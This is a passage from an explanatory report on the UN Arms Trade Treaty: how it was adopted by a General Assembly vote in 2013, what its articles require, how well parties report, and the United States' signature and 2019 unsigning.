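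More than 90 governments, including Britain, France and Germany, said that day that they were determined to secure a treaty as soon as possible. They could have taken the draft straight to the General Assembly, where Fellmeth expected it to win a two-thirds majority. But in *State Dept. on Outcome at Arms Trade Treaty Conference*, State Department spokesperson Nuland (2012) rejected a vote on the existing text and called for a second round of negotiations under the consensus rule.

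The Assembly voted that autumn, with 157 states in favor, to hold a "final" conference in March 2013 under the same rules. In the same resolution, it told the conference president to report the outcome back as soon as possible. Peter Woolcott, the Australian ambassador who became president, called this an "off-ramp" in his 2014 history of the negotiations. If consensus failed again, supporters would have a legitimate way to bring the text to a vote within days.

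### March 2013

Woolcott had nine working days. Diplomats had settled the seating of Palestine and the Holy See beforehand, and everyone knew the July draft well. Woolcott circulated three drafts, and by his own account each was stronger than the last.

Independent descriptions of the changes broadly support him. Under the July draft, any amendment would have needed consensus, while the new text allowed a three-quarters majority as a last resort. Woolcott cut the number of ratifications needed for entry into force from 65 to 50. Negotiators also dropped a sentence that would have let governments put other agreements ahead of the treaty. Alley's *Firing Blanks?* (2014) says some had ridiculed that sentence. They kept a clause protecting contracts under defence cooperation agreements and the phrase "overriding risk". *We have an Arms Trade Treaty! But the hard work starts now* (2013), a blog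 post from the day of adoption, thanked the United States "heartily" for blocking the weaker draft.

On the morning of 28 March, the last day, Woolcott learned that one state planned to block the treaty, and two others joined it later that day. He told reporters this afterwards (United Nations, *Press Conference by President of Arms Trade Treaty Conference*). The three states were Iran, North Korea and Syria.

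Mexico then tried to save the treaty inside the conference. Its delegate proposed adopting the text without a vote, arguing that the UN has no definition of consensus, and Costa Rica and Japan were among those that agreed. Russia objected, and Woolcott cut off the discussion and ruled that there was no consensus. The most detailed account of that evening is Abramson's *UN General Assembly Adopts Arms Trade Treaty In Overwhelming Vote*, though he had directed the Control Arms secretariat in 2012 and so was not a neutral observer.

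Iran complained that the treaty did not ban arms transfers to foreign occupiers. North Korea objected to exporters judging their customers' human rights records. Syria complained that governments could still arm what it called terrorist groups. All three had obvious reasons to dislike outside scrutiny of their arms supplies, but Syria had identified a real gap, because the treaty did not ban arming rebels. Russia and several other countries had also wanted such a ban. Britain and France were then trying to loosen an EU embargo so that European countries could arm Syrian rebels.

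### The vote of 2 April

Britain's UN ambassador, Mark Lyall Grant, sent the text to the Secretary-General on behalf of Mexico, Australia and others and asked for a quick vote, according to a column published by TRANSCEND, a peace research network. Costa Rica introduced the resolution. The United States, which had opposed a vote the previous July, was one of its 12 original sponsors.

The United States had wanted a veto for itself but was content to see Iran's overridden. The American negotiator, Thomas Countryman, denied any inconsistency. He said consensus would remain important "in defense of our interests", but a few states that disagreed with the whole purpose of a treaty should not ultimately be able to stop it.

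On 2 April 2013 the Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to three, with 23 abstentions. Angola, recorded as abstaining, and Cape Verde, recorded as absent, then told the UN that they had meant to vote yes, according to UNODA (2013), the UN's disarmament office. The corrected count is therefore 156 to three, with 22 abstentions. Reuters' *UN overwhelmingly approves global arms trade treaty* (2013) reported that five countries, including Zimbabwe and Venezuela, could not vote because they had not paid their UN dues, and that Venezuela said it had planned to abstain.

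Iran, North Korea and Syria cast the three votes against the treaty. The countries that abstained included Russia, China, India, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Indonesia, Cuba, Ecuador, Bolivia, Nicaragua, Sudan and Myanmar.

The United Nations' *Overwhelming Majority of States in General Assembly Say ‘Yes’* records their explanations. Cuba, Ecuador and Indonesia thought the treaty favoured exporters over importers. Bolivia's delegate said the "weapons and death industries" could rest easy. Nicaragua called it dangerous that the treaty did not mention rebel groups, because foreign-armed rebels had killed tens of thousands of its people in the 1980s. China stressed procedure and did not want the vote to set a precedent against consensus. Pakistan voted yes but complained that nobody could hold exporters to account if they ignored their new duties.

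### Universal membership or a stronger text

Throughout the negotiations, the treaty's supporters disagreed over whether to weaken the text to keep Russia and China involved. The universalists were willing to do so, but the group around Norway and Mexico was not.

The universalists had a sound practical point, because a regulatory treaty restrains only its own parties' sales. As Alley notes, a buyer that dislikes the rules can turn to a seller outside the treaty, and a single large exporter that stays out can undo much of the others' restraint.

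Javier Alcalde, a researcher who attended the July 2012 conference, took the opposite view in *2013* (2012), a policy paper from the International Catalan Institute for Peace. He thought the most sceptical countries were very unlikely to ratify, whatever concessions they received. He argued that a strong treaty could become universal later, and that the landmine ban had already influenced states that never joined it.

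Moran, a commentator sympathetic to the gun industry, went further and blamed the failure in March on overdone advocacy by an "Oslo faction" led by Austria, Mexico and Norway. That explanation fits North Korea's objection to human rights tests, but not the objections of Iran and Syria, which both complained that the text prohibited too little.

Neither camp did well in the vote. Of the five largest arms suppliers in 2008–2012, the United States, Germany and France voted for the treaty, and Russia and China abstained. Of the five largest importers, Pakistan, South Korea and Singapore voted for it, and India and China abstained. Negotiators had made concessions to Russia, China and India for four years, but none of them voted for the treaty. The concessions may still have helped, because none of the three joined Iran, North Korea and Syria in blocking consensus when Woolcott asked for it.

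Russia and India have not joined the treaty. The United States, which gained more from the drafting than any other state, signed but never ratified it. China joined some years later, as did Ecuador, the most recent state to join as of late 2026. This partly supports Alcalde's prediction that states would join over time. But they joined the compromise treaty, which China's negotiators had helped to shape, so universalists can also cite China's accession as support for their view.

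A state's vote was also a poor guide to whether it would join. In November 2026 the treaty had 118 parties, at least two of which had abstained, so at least 40 of the 156 states that supported it in 2013 were still outside it.

The record weighs against the claim that a softer text would bring in the major exporters. It can't show that a stronger text would have done better, because governments never adopted one. The concessions mostly secured American sponsorship and abstentions from Russia, China and India.

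### How supporters got past the veto

Supporters succeeded by using two procedures in sequence. They first negotiated under a consensus rule. Because any large exporter could block the text, each had a reason to negotiate seriously, and the other governments had a reason to meet its main demands. This produced a treaty that most Western exporters could vote for and that Russia, China and India could tolerate. Supporters then took the same text to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, so Iran, North Korea and Syria could no longer block it.

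The Heritage Foundation had been partly right in 2009. The conference kept to consensus until its last evening, but its rules did not bind the General Assembly.

The vote depended on having a finished text. An assembly of 193 states can vote on a treaty much more easily than it can draft one, and only five days passed between the deadlock and the vote. In July 2012 the draft still had gaps that many of its supporters wanted to fix. Kmentt thought a vote on it then would have been undesirable as well as unlikely.

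The objectors also had to be isolated. Alley writes that the war in Syria stripped its government's objection of any authority, and that Countryman was happy to vote against the three. Russia had made similar complaints but left others to block the treaty. An objection from Russia or India would probably not have changed the result, but it would have made the treaty look much more like a project of Western exporters and their allies.

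American support mattered most, as the two conferences show. The draft of July 2012 had the backing of more than 90 states but was not adopted after Washington asked for more time. By March 2013 Obama had won re-election, and Countryman believed the new text would require no change in American law, policy or procedure. American support would be much harder to win for a treaty that required the United States to give something up.

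It helped that adopting a treaty binds nobody, so Russia and China had little reason to fight over the vote.

Diplomats who took part drew different lessons. Woolcott called the UN's consensus rule "a real problem" and said that losing consensus made little difference to the treaty's effect, though it took away some of its perceived legitimacy. Daniel Prins, the conference's secretary-general, thought that another case of a tiny minority blocking a widely supported agreement would strengthen the argument for majority decisions. New Zealand's negotiator, Dell Higgie, expected no such change because many states, not just the largest, like the comfort of a veto. Governments that want to keep their veto also learned in 2013 that others can take a finished text to the General Assembly, so it is safer for them to object before negotiations on a text begin.

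## What the treaty requires and how well parties report

The Arms Trade Treaty has 28 articles. Parties must carry out the clauses that use "shall", but can choose whether to act on those that use "encouraged" or "may". Many of the "shall" clauses also contain a qualifier such as "where necessary and feasible" or "pursuant to its national laws". After reviewing the treaty article by article, Small Arms Survey concluded that the compromises needed for agreement had left "few unqualified legal obligations".

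### Which weapons and which deals

Article 2 lists eight categories of weapon: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, attack helicopters, combat aircraft, warships, missiles with their launchers, and small arms and light weapons. Negotiators took the first seven from the UN Register of Conventional Arms and added the eighth. They did not define the categories, but under Article 5 each party's own definitions of the first seven must be at least as broad as the Register's descriptions on the day the treaty took effect.

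This gave governments certainty about what they would have to control, but it also froze the list. If states later widen the Register to cover a new type of weapon, parties to the treaty don't have to control it. This problem came up in 2026. According to a briefing for delegates by Control Arms (2026), Small Arms Survey, Panama and UNIDIR told the treaty's working group that maritime security was a gap in the treaty's coverage, which leaves out uncrewed vessels, among other things.

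The treaty covers five activities, which it collectively calls "transfer": export, import, transit through a third country, trans-shipment (unloading and reloading on the way) and brokering (arranging a deal between other people). An early draft also mentioned technology transfer and manufacture under foreign licence, but neither is in the final list. So if a company licenses a foreign factory to build its rifles, the licence alone is not a transfer under the treaty.

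China resisted any explicit mention of gifts and loans, so a government that gives weapons away could argue that the treaty doesn't apply. Switzerland responded in October 2013 with a model declaration that the treaty covers gifts, loans and leases. Small Arms Survey thinks the treaty's purpose supports the Swiss reading, but each party can decide for itself.

Article 2 also exempts weapons that a state moves for its own use, as long as it keeps ownership, so an army can ship tanks to its base abroad without any assessment. According to the legal scholar Lustgarten (2015), in *The Arms Trade Treaty*, states can't use this exemption to lend weapons to an ally, because it only covers the owner's own use.

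The Arms Trade Treaty does not cover making, owning or using weapons. If an army massacres civilians with rifles made in its own country, the massacre violates other international law but not the treaty.

### Ammunition and parts

Article 3 contains the negotiators' compromise on ammunition. Parties must apply the same prohibitions and risk assessment to ammunition exports as to weapons exports, but the treaty does not require them to regulate ammunition imports, transit or brokering, prevent its diversion, keep records of it or report on it annually. A Ghanaian diplomat cited by Lustgarten compared this to including the football player but not the ball.

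The compromise that left ammunition out of the treaty's record-keeping requirements probably does the most harm in wars where guns are already plentiful. A militia can keep the same rifles for decades, but it needs a steady supply of cartridges.

Article 4 treats parts and components the same way, but only if the export is "in a form that provides the capability to assemble" a covered weapon. A complete kit clearly qualifies, but it's less clear whether a single gun barrel does. Control Arms reports that only 53 of the treaty's 118 parties regulate parts and components, most of them members of the EU or the Wassenaar Arrangement, so more than half are not meeting a binding duty.

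### National control systems

Article 5 requires each party to set up a national control system, draw up a list of controlled items, and name a responsible authority and a point of contact. The rest of the treaty depends on this article, but it doesn't prescribe how parties should design their systems.

Wilton Park's *Advancing the ATT* (2026), a report on a conference held with the British foreign ministry that January, states that just over half of the parties still have no national control system. This is a very poor figure for a treaty that works only through national controls, though it may overstate the problem. According to Control Arms, many parties lack a comprehensive control list but could control some of the same goods under laws on firearms, explosives and terrorism. Such a government might stop a crate of pistols at the border but have no procedure for an armoured vehicle.

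### The flat prohibitions

Article 6 forbids some transfers outright. A party may not authorise a transfer that would violate a Security Council measure, such as an arms embargo, or another treaty it has joined. Neither rule added much, because states already had to obey the Council and keep their treaties.

The treaty's real addition was Article 6(3), which bars a party from authorising a transfer if it knows, when it decides, that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity, grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, attacks directed against civilians, or other war crimes as defined by agreements it has joined. An early draft covered only transfers made "for the purpose of" facilitating such crimes. Lustgarten points out that this would have applied to almost no suppliers, because the supplier would have had to be an active accomplice.

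"Knowledge" is stricter on exporters than "purpose", but lawyers disagree about how much a government has to know. On one reading, it must actually be aware that the crimes will happen, which rewards officials who avoid finding out. In its model declaration, Switzerland interprets knowledge as having reliable information that gives "substantial grounds" for believing that the buyer would commit the crimes. Lustgarten would have preferred a test of reasonable likelihood, because it would force officials to look harder at what the buyer is likely to do with the weapons.

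The list of crimes omits serious violations of Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions, which protects prisoners and civilians in civil wars, although international courts treat these violations as war crimes. Exporters that have joined the treaty of the International Criminal Court are still bound, because the list also includes other war crimes defined in agreements they have joined. An exporter outside the court's treaty may be able to approve a sale that a member would have to refuse.

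### The risk assessment

If Article 6 does not forbid an export, Article 7 requires the exporting government to assess it. Officials must consider whether the arms would contribute to peace and security or undermine them. They must also consider whether someone could use the arms to commit or facilitate a serious violation of international humanitarian law or human rights law, or an offence under the terrorism and organised crime treaties that the exporter has joined.

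Most earlier agreements on arms exports did not require a violation to be "serious", so in this respect the treaty sets a higher bar for refusing a sale. It went further than any of them on gender-based violence, which Article 7(4) requires officials to take into account. But campaigners had insisted on a separate mention, and the negotiators put gender-based violence outside the list of harms that can require a refusal. A government has to refuse on this ground only if the violence also amounts to a listed harm, such as a serious violation of human rights law.

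After identifying the risks, officials consider whether anything could reduce them. They must refuse the export if an "overriding risk" remains. The EU's rule uses the term "clear risk", which refers to how big the risk is. "Overriding" suggests a comparison, but the treaty does not specify with what. According to Small Arms Survey, the term could mean either that the harm is more likely to happen than not, or that the risk of harm outweighs the good the export could do for peace and security. The United States, which pushed for the word, appeared to have the second meaning in mind. New Zealand declared that it would read "overriding" as "substantial", and Switzerland declared that it would refuse an export if harm was more likely than not.

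Translation adds to the confusion, because the six language versions differ in wording but have equal authority. In Small Arms Survey's unofficial translations, the Arabic text uses "high risk", the French and Spanish use "preponderant risk", and the Russian uses "absolute risk". The UN originally used "significant risk" in the Russian version and "clear risk" in the Spanish, but later corrected both. Read literally, the Arabic wording would require a refusal at a much lower level of risk than the Russian.

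### An application to export guided bombs

Suppose a company asks its government, which has joined the Arms Trade Treaty, for permission to sell 500 guided bombs to another state's air force. That state is fighting rebels who hold several towns, and a neighbour has fired missiles at its cities. In the past year the buyer's aircraft hit two hospitals, and the buyer says both strikes were mistakes.

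Officials first check whether the treaty covers the bombs. Bombs are not one of its eight categories of arms, but combat aircraft are, and Article 3 covers the munitions they deliver. The prohibitions and the risk assessment therefore apply, but the duties on diversion, records and annual reports do not. If the bombs had rocket motors and enough range, a government might class them as missiles, and then all the duties would apply.

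Officials next check whether the Security Council has banned arms supplies to the buyer. If it has, the application fails. An embargo by another group of states does not count for this check, although the exporter may have to respect it for other reasons. Officials also check the exporter's other treaties. If the bombs scattered small submunitions and the exporter had joined the ban on cluster munitions, it would have to refuse. In this case officials find no embargo and no conflicting treaty.

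The test of knowledge is harder to apply. If an intelligence report showed that the air force planned to bomb a market with these weapons, the government would have to refuse the sale, even to a close ally. But here it knows only that the air force has hit two hospitals. One government might learn that aid workers had given the air force the hospitals' coordinates beforehand, and conclude that it has substantial grounds to expect more such attacks. Another might accept that the pilots made errors, and decide that those errors do not give it knowledge of future crimes. The type of attack also matters. Article 6 names attacks directed against civilians, but it covers a strike on a real military target that kills far too many bystanders only if the strike is a war crime under an agreement that the exporter has joined.

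If the government decides it does not have knowledge, it moves on to Article 7. The bombs could help the buyer destroy the neighbour's missile launchers, which would count as a contribution to peace and security. They could also kill civilians in rebel-held towns. Accurate guidance protects civilians less than it might seem to, because it does not make the explosion smaller. At the UN launch of a monitoring report in August 2026, Laura Boillot of the NGO Article 36 said that a 2,000-pound bomb is likely to kill anyone within about 30 metres and can throw lethal fragments as far as 365 metres. Boillot argued that officials should weigh these facts together with the buyer's record and the pattern of civilian casualties, according to the United Nations' *Launch of the 2026 Arms Trade Treaty Monitor report* (2026).

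Officials then look for ways to lower the risk. The treaty's only suggestions are "confidence-building measures" and jointly agreed programmes. In practice the exporter could offer a lighter warhead, train the buyer's targeting staff, deliver the bombs in batches, or ask for a promise not to use them in towns. A government will value such a promise highly if it trusts the buyer, but not if it remembers a broken one. Officials should judge whether the risk is overriding only after they have considered mitigation. Control Arms put these steps in the wrong order in the first version of a flowchart it drew up for governments, and has since corrected it.

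Suppose officials in several capitals agree on the facts and put the remaining chance of a serious violation at 40 per cent, although real assessments seldom produce a number. Switzerland's reading allows the government to approve the sale, because harm is less likely than not. New Zealand's would probably require a refusal, because 40 per cent is a substantial risk. Under the American reading, the answer depends on how much the bombs would help the buyer defend itself. If the estimate rises to 60 per cent, Switzerland's reading requires a refusal, but the American one could still allow the sale, so these governments could reach different decisions without any of them acting in bad faith.

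If the government approves the sale and the air force hits a third hospital a month later, Article 7(7) "encourages" the government to reassess the licence but does not require it to. Control Arms argues that open-ended licences, which many governments issue, are inconsistent with this clause. The exporting government does not have to include the bombs in its annual report, so other parties may never learn of the sale through the treaty's own system.

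### Diversion, transit and brokering

Weapons often reach abusers through a buyer who looked acceptable. Article 11 requires parties to take measures against diversion. The treaty does not define the term, but it broadly means that weapons end up with someone the exporter did not authorise. An exporting government must assess this risk and consider how to reduce it, for example by checking the companies involved or asking for more paperwork. The article lists refusing the export as one option among several, so a government that finds a high risk of diversion does not have to refuse the sale on that ground alone, unless the diversion could lead to one of the harms in Article 7.

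The rules on import, transit and brokering are looser still. Importing states must regulate imports "where necessary", and transit states must regulate shipments "where necessary and feasible". Parties must take measures on brokering, but the treaty only suggests examples, such as a register of brokers. This is partly because Canada objected during the negotiations to requiring states to "regulate" brokers. Control Arms reports that a significant number of parties still have no controls on brokering, though brokers are often behind the shell companies and false documents that make diversion possible.

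The record-keeping rule was a step backwards for small arms. Article 12 requires parties to keep their export records for ten years. UN members had already agreed, in a non-binding 2005 agreement on tracing weapons, to keep records of small arms transfers for at least twenty. A rifle can easily remain in use for longer than either period. For tanks and aircraft, though, no earlier global agreement had legally required record-keeping.

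### The exporter judges its own case

No international body reviews a government's decision under Article 7. The treaty has no inspectors, no court of its own, and no penalty for a party that approves a sale it should have refused. Article 14 requires each party to enforce its national laws but doesn't specify any punishment. The Secretariat, which the treaty confines to a "minimized structure", collects reports and organises meetings. The parties' annual conference can discuss how to interpret the treaty and make recommendations. If one party thinks another has broken the rules, Article 19 provides for consultation. The dispute can go to negotiation, arbitration or court only if both sides agree.

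Negotiators accepted this because few governments would let outsiders rule on their arms sales. As a result, the treaty offers no authoritative way to tell an honest mistake from a dishonest assessment. In the example of the guided bombs, a government that wanted the contract could record the risk as 30 per cent, and no other party would have a right to see the file.

Article 26 forbids parties to cite the treaty as grounds for voiding defence cooperation agreements with one another. India, a major arms importer, had wanted to stop its suppliers from using the treaty to get out of long-term deals. It's uncertain how much this clause weakens the rest of the treaty. Refusing one shipment is arguably not the same as voiding an agreement, and Article 26 protects obligations under other agreements only where they are consistent with the treaty. The clause also applies only between parties, and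 India has not joined, so its text doesn't cover India's contracts.

Parties could fix some of these weaknesses by amending the treaty, but this is difficult. They have been able to propose amendments since December 2020, but the conference can consider them only every three years, and only if a majority of parties agree. As a last resort, a three-quarters majority can adopt an amendment. It takes effect once the number of acceptances equals a majority of the parties, and it binds only the states that have accepted it. An updated list of weapons could therefore apply in some exporting countries but not others.

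Leaving the treaty is much easier. A party can withdraw by giving ninety days' notice. It must still meet obligations from its time as a member, including unpaid dues, but once the notice period ends it can approve sales that the treaty would have forbidden.

### Is the vagueness deliberate?

Most treaties start by defining their terms. Bromund (2021), of the Heritage Foundation, argues in *The Biden Administration's Conventional Arms Transfer Policy Should Not Be Handcuffed* that the Arms Trade Treaty doesn't because governments would never have agreed on the definitions. He calls the treaty "vague, not through carelessness, but by design". Lustgarten, who is much more sympathetic to arms control, traces the text to conflicts between national interests. The United States published a list of "redlines" in 2010, and other states had to compromise because it was too powerful to ignore.

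Small Arms Survey attributes some of the missing detail to real differences between legal systems and some to small countries' fear of the expense. But it agrees that certain exporters wanted to limit their obligations to what they were already doing.

The two critics draw opposite conclusions. Lustgarten thought in 2015 that it was too early to judge the treaty, and that reformers should focus on national law and administration rather than international law. Bromund worries that the treaty will demand too much. Because nobody has defined its human rights standards, he expects activists and lawyers to keep raising them, pulling governments along "like a conveyor belt". In his view, democracies would be bound by rules they never agreed to while dictatorships ignored them. He argues that the treaty would have stopped the United States from sending aid to Stalin in 1942, because Stalin used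 American trucks to deport people from Georgia.

That example is weak because ordinary trucks are not among the eight categories, and the American reading of "overriding" was meant to let a government weigh the harm against the benefit of defeating a worse enemy. Bromund's argument is stronger on Article 6, which allows no such weighing. A government would have to refuse tanks to an ally it knew would use them for crimes against humanity, even in a desperate war.

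The treaty's supporters accept that its terms are open to interpretation and regard this as normal for a new standard. Control Arms describes the treaty as a global norm "against which states' practice will be measured". On this view, governments and courts work out what "overriding" means by deciding cases, as judges have done with words like "reasonable". Some evidence supports this view. New Zealand and Switzerland announced stricter readings within months of the vote. Parties have written a voluntary guide to Articles 6 and 7, and in 2026 the chair of their working group proposed adding the corrected flowchart, which guides officials through a six-step assessment of gender-based violence. New Zealand's export criteria now mention the danger of explosive weapons in towns, and the Netherlands publishes the licences it refuses, with reasons.

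But standards can grow through practice only if others can see how governments apply the treaty. Boillot said that most governments explain very little about how they weighed evidence of civilian harm. According to Wilton Park, comparing individual licensing decisions could discourage states from taking part and damage trust, especially among those still building their systems. When an Egyptian NGO, Maat for Peace, asked the working group in 2026 to look at arms exports bound for Sudan, delegations expressed concern and agreed to no follow-up. The parties now share a fair amount of guidance on assessing risk but have hardly any shared record of how governments have decided real cases. The main exception is litigation, such as the cases over arms for Yemen and Gaza.

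### How well parties report

Reporting is the only area where outsiders can measure compliance. Article 13 requires each party to send an initial report on its laws and control system within a year of joining, and to update it when these change. By 31 May each year, each party must also report its exports and imports of the eight categories of weapon for the previous calendar year.

By August 2026, 94 of the 116 parties that owed an initial report (81 per cent) had sent one. The ATT Monitor, a Control Arms project that tracks compliance, gives the same percentage. A slide in *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026), presented to the parties that month, gives 85 per cent for the same two numbers, which must be a mistake. Few governments keep these reports current. More than half are over nine years old, and by the Secretariat's count parties have sent only eight updates.

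Annual reporting looks worse. According to the ATT Monitor, the share of parties that reported fell from 87 per cent for 2015 to 68 per cent (77 of 113) for 2024. By late August 2026, 61 per cent (70 of 115) had reported for 2025.

These figures exaggerate the decline, because governments often report years late and every late report raises an older year's total. Bromund complained in 2021 that only 59 parties had sent their latest reports, which covered 2020. By August 2026 the Secretariat had 79 for that year. Nijs, a policy officer at the Secretariat, compares the rate at the first conference after each year with the rate now:

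| Year of transfers | Reported by first conference | Reported by August 2026 | Share of reports kept private |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 72% | 87% | 8% |
| 2017 | 54% | 75% | 15% |
| 2020 | 54% | 75% | 35% |
| 2023 | 57% | 72% | 30% |
| 2024 | 64% | 69% | 31% |
| 2025 | 61% | 61% | 30% |

The figure for 2024 is 69 per cent here because one more report had come in. Measured at the same stage, reporting dropped sharply after the first year and has since recovered a little. The longer trend is still disappointing, because the number of parties that owed a report rose by 52 between 2015 and 2024 but the number of reports rose by only 25.

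Growing secrecy is a bigger problem. Article 13 requires that reports "shall be made available, and distributed to States Parties", and the comma leaves it unclear whether the public is entitled to see them. Governments can tick a box to keep a report private, and nearly a third now do, compared with 8 per cent for 2015. China and Brazil reported privately for 2024.

Public reports can also be too vague to use. The ATT Monitor calls a report "meaningfully transparent" if it meets five criteria:

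- The report is public.
- It breaks the figures down by type of weapon.
- It names the countries that supplied or received the weapons.
- It states whether the figures are for licences or actual deliveries.
- It gives the number of items or their value.

Almost half of the reports for 2015 passed, but for 2024 only 26 parties submitted one that did, or 23 per cent of those required to report. ATT Monitor's *The 2026 Report* (2026) describes this as the lowest level so far. Late reports may raise the figure slightly, but probably not enough to change that finding. Peru submitted the most consistently detailed report, so shortages of money and staff don't fully explain poor reporting. According to Wilton Park, some governments worry about national security or political embarrassment, and others find the paperwork a burden.

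Outsiders usually can't check an exporter's report against the importer's because most of the matching reports don't exist. The Monitor counted about 500,000 exported items of major weapons in the public reports for 2024 but only 30,000 imported ones, mainly because many of the largest importers have not joined the treaty.

Even perfect reports would not show whether a government had met the treaty's central obligation, because they do not include the risk assessment or the government's reasons for approving the sale. They do show which weapons went where, which can prompt questions about a particular buyer.

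### A five-year strategy

In August 2025 the parties accepted a British proposal to write the treaty's first five-year strategy, which they are supposed to adopt by August 2027. The strategy is meant to concentrate limited money and staff on a few priorities and to let parties measure whether the treaty is having any effect. Draft elements were on the agenda of their conference in Geneva in August 2026.

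Governments and campaigners have different hopes for the strategy. The Wilton Park report suggests starting with national control systems and lists, and using the early years to collect better data. For Articles 6 and 7, it recommends "peer-learning" through anonymous case studies, simulations and self-assessments, and advises against framing this work as "compliance enforcement". Control Arms supports the strategy but wants a systematic review of where parties have failed to carry out the treaty and which provisions they need to clarify. Andrea Varisco, who leads the ATT Monitor, wants parties to discuss actual decisions to stop or limit arms transfers, and to use them as evidence that the treaty works. Several parties have made such decisions in recent years, though Varisco acknowledged that they did not always give the treaty as their main reason.

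## The United States, China and the other large exporters

A regulatory treaty requires less of governments than a ban does, so it should have a better chance of winning over powerful states. The Arms Trade Treaty is a fair test of this, because its negotiators gave the largest exporters much of what they wanted. *Status of Participation* (Solmirano, 2026), a presentation to the treaty's annual conference, lists 118 parties, 25 signatories and 52 other states that had neither signed nor joined by August 2026. The United States, which exports more major weapons than the next seven countries combined, is one of the 25 signatories but no longer intends to join.

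### How much of the trade the treaty covers

The Stockholm institute SIPRI estimates each country's share of the world's exports of major arms, such as aircraft, warships, tanks and missiles. It measures the volume of weapons delivered, including military aid, so its figures do not show how much money changed hands. They also leave out most small arms. George, Djokic and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025*, give the latest shares. Adding up the 25 largest exporters of 2021–25 by their position on the treaty in August 2026 produces these totals:

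| Position in August 2026 | Countries among the top 25 | Share of exports, 2016–20 | Share of exports, 2021–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | 19, including France, Germany, China, Italy, the United Kingdom and South Korea | 36% | 42% |
| Signatories | United States, Israel, Türkiye, Ukraine | 41% | 48.5% |
| Neither | Russia, Iran | 21% | 7% |

Solmirano counts the 50 largest exporters and gets almost the same result for 2021–25: 43 per cent for parties, 48.5 per cent for signatories and 8.5 per cent for the rest.

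Large exporters outside the treaty make a smaller share of recorded arms exports than they did in 2020, because Russia's share has fallen. Alley (2022), in *UN Arms Trade Treaty's Difficult First Decade*, wrote that eight of the top 25 exporters in 2020 were not parties, and that they made 62 per cent of recorded exports. In the latest figures, six of the top 25 are not parties, and they make about 56 per cent. The same six countries made 62 per cent in 2016–20, and none of them has joined since. Russia's share dropped from 21 to 6.8 per cent between the two periods, while the American share rose from 36 to 42 per cent. The ATT Secretariat counted 33 parties among the top 50 exporters of 2019–23, and its latest count is also 33.

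Supporters often cite the more favourable figure that 86 per cent of the top 50 exporters are parties or signatories (Wilton Park, *Universalisation*, 2026). On Solmirano's figures, these two groups account for more than 90 per cent of the world's exports, but over half of that comes from signatories, which don't have to assess their sales under the treaty. The United States accounts for most of the signatories' share. Without it, parties account for about 72 per cent of exports.

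The treaty covers importers much less well than exporters. Ukraine, India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Pakistan received 35 per cent of the world's major arms in 2021–25, and none of them is a party to it. Exporters that have joined must still assess their sales to these countries, but the countries themselves do not have to report what they import.

### The American signature

John Kerry, then Secretary of State, signed the treaty for the United States in September 2013. To become a party, the country also needed the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. President Obama sent the treaty to the Senate, which never gave its consent. A majority of senators opposed the treaty, as Bromund and Mosley (2023) note in *How Progressives Enable China's Exploitation of the Arms Trade Treaty*, a Heritage Foundation paper.

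The State Department argued that joining the treaty would give Washington a basis for insisting that other countries improve their controls. American practice would not have to change, it said, because US controls "already meet or exceed the requirements of the Treaty", as quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Goal at the Conference of States Parties*. That argument made joining look easy, but it also made the treaty look unnecessary, and it did not address the National Rifle Association's claim that the treaty threatened American gun owners.

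That claim was wrong. The treaty covers trade across borders, and the Congressional Research Service found that it does not affect sales among private citizens (Responsible Statecraft, 2020). The claim still shaped American policy. On 26 April 2019, President Trump told the association's members in Indianapolis that his administration would never let "foreign bureaucrats" trample on their right to bear arms. "We're taking our signature back," he said (SBS, Australia). He also signed a request for the Senate to return the treaty (Heritage Foundation, *Key Steps for the U.S. After the Unsigning*).

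The administration's second argument, quoted by Bromund and Mosley, was that the treaty failed to stop irresponsible sales and gave critics a platform for constraining American sales to allies. This objection was more serious than the one about gun owners, because campaigners do use the treaty to challenge sales to friendly governments. In July 2019 the United States formally notified the UN Secretary-General that it did not intend to ratify the treaty, according to SIPRI (2021).

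### What unsigning changed

The Stimson Center's *Biden's Missed Opportunity on the Arms Trade Treaty* points out that neither the treaty nor international law provides a procedure for unsigning. The July letter did release the United States from a signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, so Alley goes slightly too far in describing unsigning as having no legal meaning. But the letter did not erase the signature, so the Secretariat still lists the United States as a signatory, with a footnote.

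The letter ended a small duty and did not legalise any arms sales. American law governed the country's exports both before and after it. The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 limits foreign buyers to using American arms for certain purposes, such as self-defence and internal security, and lets Congress review large sales. The Stimson Center's *Why Is the Biden Administration Still Silent on Arms Trade Treaty* says that US law and regulations already reflected the treaty's measures.

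Critics worried more about influence. In Global Issues' *US Takes Back Signature on Arms Trade Treaty* (2019), the arms trade specialist Dr Goldring argued that a government that abandons a standard loses leverage when it asks others to raise theirs. The Stimson Center adds that China now holds leadership roles in the treaty's meetings while the United States cannot influence the process. Such losses of influence are plausible but hard to detect. No other signatory has withdrawn its signature, though membership growth did slow. Five states joined in 2019 and five in 2020, bringing the total to 110, according to Varisco, Maletta and Robin, and only eight more had joined by August 2026. The American decision may have contributed, but growth would have slowed anyway once the willing states had joined. American arms companies do not seem to have suffered, since US exports grew by 27 per cent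 between 2016–20 and 2021–25.

### From Biden to the "America First" strategy

Joe Biden promised as a candidate to return to the treaty. He could have reversed the 2019 notice with another letter, without asking the Senate. His administration first reviewed its general policy on arms transfers, which took until February 2023. The Stimson Center describes the resulting policy, which never mentions the treaty, as close to it in substance and often in wording. Agencies later agreed on a package to send the treaty back to the Senate, but the administration sent neither the package nor the letter. Officials told campaigners privately that they had higher priorities and feared opponents would link the treaty to gun control before an election.

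The gun lobby's argument continued to influence policy after the president who had acted on it left office. The next administration agreed with the treaty's content and needed only a letter to restore the country's position, but it still judged that the political damage would be too great.

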